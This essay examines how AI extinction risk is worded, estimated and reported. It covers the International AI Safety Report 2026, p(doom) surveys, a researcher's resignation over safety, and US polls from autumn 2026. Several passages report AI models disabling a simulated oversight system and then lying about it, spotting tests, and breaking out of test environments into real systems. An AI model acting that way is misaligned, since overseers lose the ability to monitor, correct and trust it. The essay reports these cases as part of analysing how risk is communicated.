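Governments have good reason to want an account of AI's risks that doesn't depend on the companies selling AI. They commissioned one at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and chose Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the statement on extinction risk from AI that May, to chair it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio and his colleagues tried to describe this choice between false alarms and misses without pushing readers either way.

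More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel, which commented on the text but could not overrule the writers. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change the world over decades. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the reviewers. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any writer or adviser, or any government that supported the work. Bengio and colleagues recommend no policies. They describe both positions where experts disagree, and try to explain the difference.

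### What the words commit the writers to

One of the most contested subjects in the review is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. They think this would require an AI able to undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and a setting that gives it the opportunity.

| Wording | What it commits the writers to |
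|---|---|
| "some experts give credence to" outcomes as bad as extinction | Such experts exist. The phrase does not reveal how many there are or whether the writers agree. |
| "early signs of relevant capabilities" | Researchers have observed something, and others can check it. |
| "not at levels that would enable loss of control" | A claim about the models of late 2025, which a single clear case would refute. |
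| "could require substantial advance preparation" | Waiting for proof may be a mistake, but "could" fits almost any probability. |

The early signs came mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues add that attempts at such behaviour usually failed in basic ways or were caught by researchers.

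The section on loss of control describes the harm clearly but gives no probability or date. This avoids exaggeration, but an official could not tell from the section alone whether a precaution was worthwhile. The phrase "some experts" would be accurate whether 3% or 60% of experts feared extinction.

### From the text to the headlines

Reporters focused on different parts of the review. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) was closest to the review's passage on loss of control, because Bengio told its reporter that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that "we can't be in total denial". The review reported, in drier language, that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected.

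BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* had a worried headline but prominently stated that the future pace of progress was hard to predict. The headline of heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* called existing safety practices "insufficient". That was fair for many high-stakes uses, but Bengio and colleagues had also written that technical safeguards were improving. A small blog, Daily AI Bites, left out the caution altogether. It said "We are not even close" to being ready and that more than 30 countries had endorsed the findings, when they had only nominated advisers.

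Careful wording can also confuse an editor. In July 2026 a separate United Nations panel, which Bengio co-chairs, published a preliminary report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him saying that "science currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. The sentence has two negatives and is compatible with any probability above zero. It may have led to The Jerusalem Post's headline *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, which mistakenly presents science as what AI could harm.

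### Too late and too calm?

A review that takes a year to write can be out of date soon after it appears. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

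People stopped the breach, so it did not refute the February claim about loss of control. The UN panel used a looser definition, under which humans have lost control if they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI. But the February statement that the relevant behaviour appeared in rudimentary forms in laboratories was now out of date.

The panel's brief shows one way to reduce the delay. It covered a single incident and came out within weeks as an unedited advance version. It also stated uncertainty unusually well. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not take its uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

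Cautious wording may also hide how worried the writers are. Two days after the brief appeared, Bengio told the UN Security Council that its members faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). In 2023 he had put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal. Someone who read only the review he chaired would not learn his estimate or how strongly he felt.

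The best defence is that the two texts serve different purposes. Hinton and Narayanan could both advise on the review because neither had to adopt the other's conclusion, and a minister can learn from it what people on both sides accept. Bengio can argue for his own view under his own name. This works only if audiences distinguish the two texts, which is difficult when people introduce him as the chair of an international review.

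### What readers hear in "very likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has tried to make such wording more exact by giving its probability words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a chance above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "virtually certain" above 99%.

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the words this way. They asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from IPCC reports, such as one saying that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent, and to write down the probability each sentence conveyed. DeSmog reported that about three quarters put "very likely" below 90%, and nearly half put it below 66%, the IPCC's minimum for "likely".

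Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* explains that some volunteers had no guide to the words, some could consult the IPCC's table, and others saw the numbers printed beside the words in each sentence. The table helped only a little, and printing the numbers helped more. A later study in many countries confirmed the advantage of printing the numbers, but even then only 40% of people gave answers that matched the IPCC's definitions. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma that readers' own beliefs about the climate may have influenced their answers.

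Readers tended to give numbers closer to 50% than scientists intended, so strong claims sound weaker than they should and small chances can sound larger. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, which reports an experiment with science students, also warns that fixed terms could lead readers to underestimate the chance of the most severe outcomes. "Very unlikely" in the IPCC's sense covers both a 2% and a 9% chance of extinction from AI, and a precaution might be worth taking at 9% but not at 2%.

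*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, found that stating uncertainty only slightly reduced people's trust in numbers and their source, though writers sometimes leave out numbers and ranges for fear of losing the public's trust. The five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, presented 5,780 people with facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, and most of the fall in trust came when it was stated in words rather than as a numerical range.

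This is encouraging for anyone who wants to be open about uncertainty, though the experiments dealt with quantities that statisticians can measure, such as migration. A range around the chance of human extinction comes from opinions rather than data, and readers may trust it less, with good reason.

### "5%" and "over a third"

People in the AI industry call such an opinion a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The best-known survey of these opinions is now three years old. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked about AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, including how good or bad its long-run effects would be. The median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. The mean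 was 9%, and 38% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

To see how these figures fit together, suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 30%. The median is 5%, the mean is 8.4%, and four of the ten give at least 10%. A journalist could accurately write either "experts put the risk at 5%" or "four in ten experts see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe". The first sounds as if experts agree on a small number, while the second suggests a large worried faction and leaves out that most researchers gave a lower figure. Unsurprisingly, the proposal for a treaty quoted the 38%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) rounded it to 40% and changed "at least 10%" to "more than 10%", which matters because 10% is a round number that people often choose.

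Wording affected the answers as well. Grace and colleagues asked different groups three more direct questions.

| Cause of extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind, even though the first risk is part of the second and cannot be more probable. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

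Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those who had thought more about AI's risks tended to rate them higher. Learning about the risks may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the source of another much-quoted and even older comparison, a tournament held between June and October 2022. It brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median AI specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Participants had months to persuade each other and were offered money for doing it well, but the gap did not close. Specialists may overrate the danger because worry drew many of them to the field. But the superforecasters'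 good record on questions that resolve within a year or two is limited evidence of skill at questions about 2100.

### The newest figures

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. Several other recent studies give figures that look comparable but measure different things.

| Source | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
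|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid AI progress | The same | 2100 | 10% |
| Delphi study of 272 experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion lost, for example | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 10% |

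The third row comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which questioned experts over several rounds (the Delphi method). The experts called these outcomes "catastrophic", but a loss of $100 billion is far less severe than the end of humanity. The last row comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asked AI models one of Grace and colleagues' questions. The models learned from what people have written, so their answer is not independent evidence.

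The institute's two figures differ fivefold, so anyone who quotes only one is also choosing an assumption about speed. The panel also considered a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median member of the public gave this a 35% chance, lower than the median expert's 62% and the median superforecaster's 70%.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster progress. The two surveys may have asked different questions, but the difference in results is large.

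### "A hunch with a percent sign"

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to all such numbers. A rain forecast draws on physics and long records, but there is no record of AI causing extinction. A p(doom) is therefore "a hunch with a percent sign", and its authority comes from the speaker's reputation. She argues that averaging many of them only turns a lot of baseless numbers into one. She quotes Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say forecasters have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches about extinction better than anyone else's.

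Personal estimates support much of this complaint. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Shendruk lists Dario Amodei at 10–25% in a table of extinction estimates, but he was talking about something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, which need not mean extinction. Her article also changes an Anthropic researcher's "within the next decade" to "by 2030". Even a carefully chosen number can mislead when its date or definition is lost.

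A writer who gives no number still has to use a word like "could" or "plausible", and readers will supply their own numbers for it. A stated figure at least lets others see the disagreement and ask what would change it. Grace and colleagues accept that researchers are unreliable forecasters, but reply that everyone has to rely on educated guesses and that researchers' guesses draw on relevant knowledge. They add that averages of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging helps only when people's errors differ, though, and researchers who read the same papers may make the same errors. A range given with its date, conditions and reasons avoids most of the false precision. Bengio and colleagues could have included one, since they did print forecasts of AI's capabilities.

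Forecasters can also build a track record on questions that will resolve sooner. The institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first release on safety grounds by 2030, and anyone will be able to check whether that happened.

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do offer another check. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems within 27 years. Their examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these, or substantially help to, by 2040. The second question was easier to satisfy because substantial help also counted. The institute's panel thought rapid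 progress would make a catastrophe five times as likely, so experts who expect such milestones too late may also underestimate the danger.

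## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the polls of autumn 2026

Television news seldom reports experts' estimates of the chance of extinction, but it reported one in September 2026, after a researcher left Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X.

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. On the evening of 8 September, California time, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives chose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

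The later posts were more measured. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He was "optimistic about the potential for coordination" among American companies, but thought preventing a global race might require something as costly as a temporary ban on improving models. He ended by urging researchers at the companies to call for different conditions.

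### Why this resignation spread

The posts got more than 100 million views overnight, which *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, misreported as more than 100 million people. The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Fewer than one view in 200 led to a like.

Even so, Coxon's resignation reached an unusually large audience. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared its reach with that of two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Unlike Coxon, both men had worked on safety.

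Coxon's colleagues backed him in public. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), replied that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said "extreme caution" was needed now.

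paddo argues that these replies, more than the original message, explain the reach. That is plausible, but the summer had also prepared the audience. OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

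The replies bore out Coxon's main claim, about what people at these companies believe, but did little to show that the belief is correct.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In the essay, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that a global agreement including China follow eventually. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, whereas Coxon thought a temporary ban might be necessary. They also disagreed about who should decide. Coxon wrote that nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack", while Amodei's first step was a commitment that Anthropic made on its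 own.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay within hours. Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that President Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China and on 14 September called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy".

### What the headlines kept

The most important qualification in Coxon's posts was the word "could". Many headlines kept it, including CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill"*, but other details were not preserved as well.

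PBS News' *AI researcher warns companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) nearly reversed Coxon's point about Anthropic in its headline. He thought people there understood the risks very well and carried on anyway, as the programme's own summary correctly said. Fortune's headline described his alarm at "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", but he spent most of those years at OpenAI. He had also told the news site Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals; he was worried about where competition would lead.

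The dates were easy to confuse. "By the end of the decade" means within about four years, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" means within ten. On 11 September Coxon gave his own estimate of a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years if AI companies did not get things under control. TMZ headlined the interview *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) and opened the article by promising to say how much time was left. Coxon's estimate leaves a 90% chance that people survive the ten years, and it does not give a date for extinction. Two days earlier, in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), TMZ had summarised him as saying that nobody needed to worry about AI wiping out the world "yet".

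Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, explains that predicting extinction by 2030 involves more than predicting dangerous abilities by then. Anyone who predicts extinction is also claiming that somebody will deploy those abilities, that they will defeat every safeguard, and that they will then kill everyone, all in the same few years. Each step needs its own argument. Davila Montenegro, a physicist, wants editors to say in the opening paragraphs whether an alarming claim comes from an experiment, a forecast or a hypothetical story.

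Several reports made clear that Hubinger's estimate was a personal judgment. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) also set out what Coxon had not claimed, such as that the companies' safety work was fake. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) repeated a BBC phrase that included both the number and the word "could". This wording muddled the estimate, because Hubinger evidently meant a 10% chance that AI *will* kill everyone, which is a stronger claim than a 10% chance that it *could*.

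Television conveyed the mood better than the reasoning. On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Viewers learned that a Nobel laureate took the figure seriously, but not how anyone had arrived at it. Some of the drama came from Coxon himself, who told CBS that the development of AI did not look very different from the film *Terminator*.

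His posts were largely accurate about the companies, although "the people building AI" suggests that everyone there agrees. But he also wrote, without qualification, that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight", and that no other human activity was as dangerous. Even if he believed those two claims, they raised more fear than his evidence justified.

### An honest warning, a distraction or a bid for control

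People who believed Coxon pointed out that he had given up his Anthropic shares. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that the company's staff must stay six months before they own any shares, and that he left after four. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had usually waited until they owned their shares. Coxon still had a financial stake in the industry through his OpenAI shares, but a ban on improving models would probably reduce their value.

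Some critics attacked Coxon's experience instead. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Gary Marcus thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction but defended his experience in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He wrote that false claims about Coxon's time at Anthropic were circulating, possibly from an inaccurate AI-written profile, and that more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI hardly made Coxon a beginner.

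Marcus also pointed out, as most coverage did not, that Coxon was in a good position to report what his colleagues thought, but that building language models had not taught him how a machine might defeat all of humanity. Marcus complained that neither Coxon nor anyone else who shares his fear had explained convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting people gone to killing every one of them. It is fair to ask that of someone who gives a date. But the lack of a convincing explanation doesn't show that the chance is negligible, and Marcus needed stronger evidence to rule out extinction by 2030, as his headline did.

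The science writer Philip Ball questioned why anyone had treated these men as authorities. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public, drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He says politicians and journalists have little practice in questioning scientists, so they accepted that the people who make the technology must know best. Ball wants to challenge this framing, and he thinks that arguing about whether the figure should be 10% or 1% concedes it.

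The *Newsnight* exchange supports Ball's account of how deferential the coverage was. His account of where the story came from is less convincing, because he himself mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man ran an AI company. The numbers are also harder to dismiss than he suggests. If the chance really were 10%, the public would need to know, whoever had framed the discussion.

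In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, the Intercept columnist Natasha Lennard (2026) found it suspicious that executives began to talk about extinction just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She argued that, whatever the executives believed, such talk was a convenient way to avoid answering for harms already under way. The strength of her argument is that it doesn't depend on anyone lying. But the summer's break-ins could also explain the timing, and experiments have found that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms. Lennard also acknowledged that AI shares had fallen during the scare, which counts against the idea that the warnings were an advertisement.

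Critics on the right suspected a campaign. They noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three AI policy accounts had shared the post within 15 minutes. As paddo points out, this happens when someone gives a newspaper a story in advance, as people who want attention ordinarily do. Others called Coxon a Democratic operative, but Marcus saw no real evidence for that.

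A more serious form of the suspicion is that companies that agree to slow down together are agreeing to limit competition, as a cartel does, and that the largest might end up writing rules that keep smaller rivals out. A year earlier, David Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting this. The worry is reasonable about Amodei's proposal, and anyone can test it by checking whether the limits are as strict for the companies that suggested them as for newcomers. It doesn't fit Coxon well, because he objected to private companies making the decision at all.

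### What the pollsters asked

Polls followed within days. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that Public First, a London company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* appeared on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 30 September. On 8 October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre.

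Two other polls help show what people thought before Coxon's post. One is a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025. The other is YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares its results with those from 2023. Its interviews probably took place before the post, because YouGov published it while its website still featured a poll of 28–31 August as that week's poll.

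| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Whether AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% thought it likely |
| YouGov, probably before 8 September 2026 | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
| Politico, 13–15 September | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
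| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, 8 October | The speed of AI development | 64% "too fast" |

The three Politico figures add up to 63%, which news reports rounded to two-thirds. Landymore (2026) covered the poll under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but the largest of the three groups had called the risk only moderate.

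The questions differ in ways that change the percentages. Whether people say they are "concerned" depends on both how probable they think a disaster is and how much it would matter. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% has good reason to be concerned, by the same reasoning as the cost-loss rule, but would not call it likely. People could also agree with Quinnipiac's "could potentially" wording even if they thought the outcome was unlikely.

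Suppose ten people put the chance of extinction at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%. If people become concerned at 1%, call a risk moderate from 5% and call an event likely above 50%, then eight of the ten are concerned, six see at least a moderate risk and two think extinction likely. Three pollsters could therefore report 80%, 60% and 20% for the same ten people because they asked different questions.

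Real respondents are less consistent than this. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities found that half of Americans put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15% or less, so it is surprising that in 2025, 53% called the destruction of humanity likely. Opinion may have changed a lot in between. But people also use "likely" loosely, and a question about whether AI will ever destroy humanity covers a much longer period than one that stops at 2100.

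Questions about policy vary just as much. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while 47% chose slowing down. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Some people who would choose a slowdown evidently choose a pause when a poll offers no middle option.

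### What September changed

Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argued that the message was old but people were now scared enough to believe it. The polls give this little support. In October 2025, eleven months before Coxon resigned, a majority already said the destruction of humanity was likely. In a 2023 survey by another pollster, 61% said AI threatened humanity's future.

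No pollster appears to have asked the same question about extinction shortly before and shortly after his post, and the difference between 53% in one poll and 63% or 73% in another could come entirely from the wording. The closest before-and-after comparison is Quinnipiac's question about daily life. In September, 53% expected AI to do them more harm than good, little changed from March. That suggests the scare did not make people more negative about AI in general, though someone can expect a chatbot to be useful at work and still come to fear superintelligence.

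People's fear may have become more intense even if the number of fearful people did not grow. The shares who were "very" concerned (38%) and "almost certain" (17%) are striking, but there are no earlier answers to the same questions to compare them with. A rise also could not be attributed to Coxon alone. The day before the CBS poll came out, OpenAI disclosed six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns* (2026), and by then three of the industry's most powerful men had called for a slower pace.

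Only attention clearly changed, and it reached politicians. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, which he had been preparing before Coxon resigned. This attention may matter more than a shift in opinion. If most people were already worried, they lacked a sign that others were worried too and that it was respectable to say so. paddo, borrowing a term from Zvi Mowshowitz, calls this a "preference cascade", in which people who have kept a view to themselves express it once enough others do.

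### The partisan divide

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about the end of humanity. By 2026, YouGov found that the shares were 61% and 44%. If YouGov did its interviews before the post, Trump's "sick conspiracy" remark cannot have caused this gap. His government had already been promoting AI as an economic priority for some time, which may have put liberals off AI, but the figures don't show why their views changed.

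The parties are closer than this suggests. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain". They differed more over what to do. A pause was favoured by 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters, though slightly fewer Trump voters (40%) wanted development to continue. The interviews took place while Trump was still making his opinion known, so his supporters may since have moved towards it. In Kahan's experiment on nanotechnology, the opinions of people with different values diverged only after they had learned something about the subject.

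### What a percentage leaves out

A person who tells a pollster that AI might destroy humanity may be thinking of a superintelligence with its own goals, a terrorist with a new virus or something from a film. Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Coxon warned about the second danger, so many of the people whom headlines counted as sharing his fear were probably more afraid of something else. To find out what they feared, a pollster would have to ask them to explain in their own words how the disaster would happen.

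Opinions of the AI leaders giving the warnings were also mixed. About half of respondents to the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible, since someone can believe that Amodei is frightened and still not trust him to decide what happens next.

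The polls also don't show what anybody will do. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and nobody asked whether they would pay more for a safer product, stop using a tool they rely on at work or change their vote. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had not told the public what to do. His only direct request was to researchers at the AI companies, and the best evidence of whether it worked would be how many of them stopped, spoke up or left. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports a more practical answer from security experts, who thought the break-ins already on record justified tighter oversight, whatever anyone believed about extinction.
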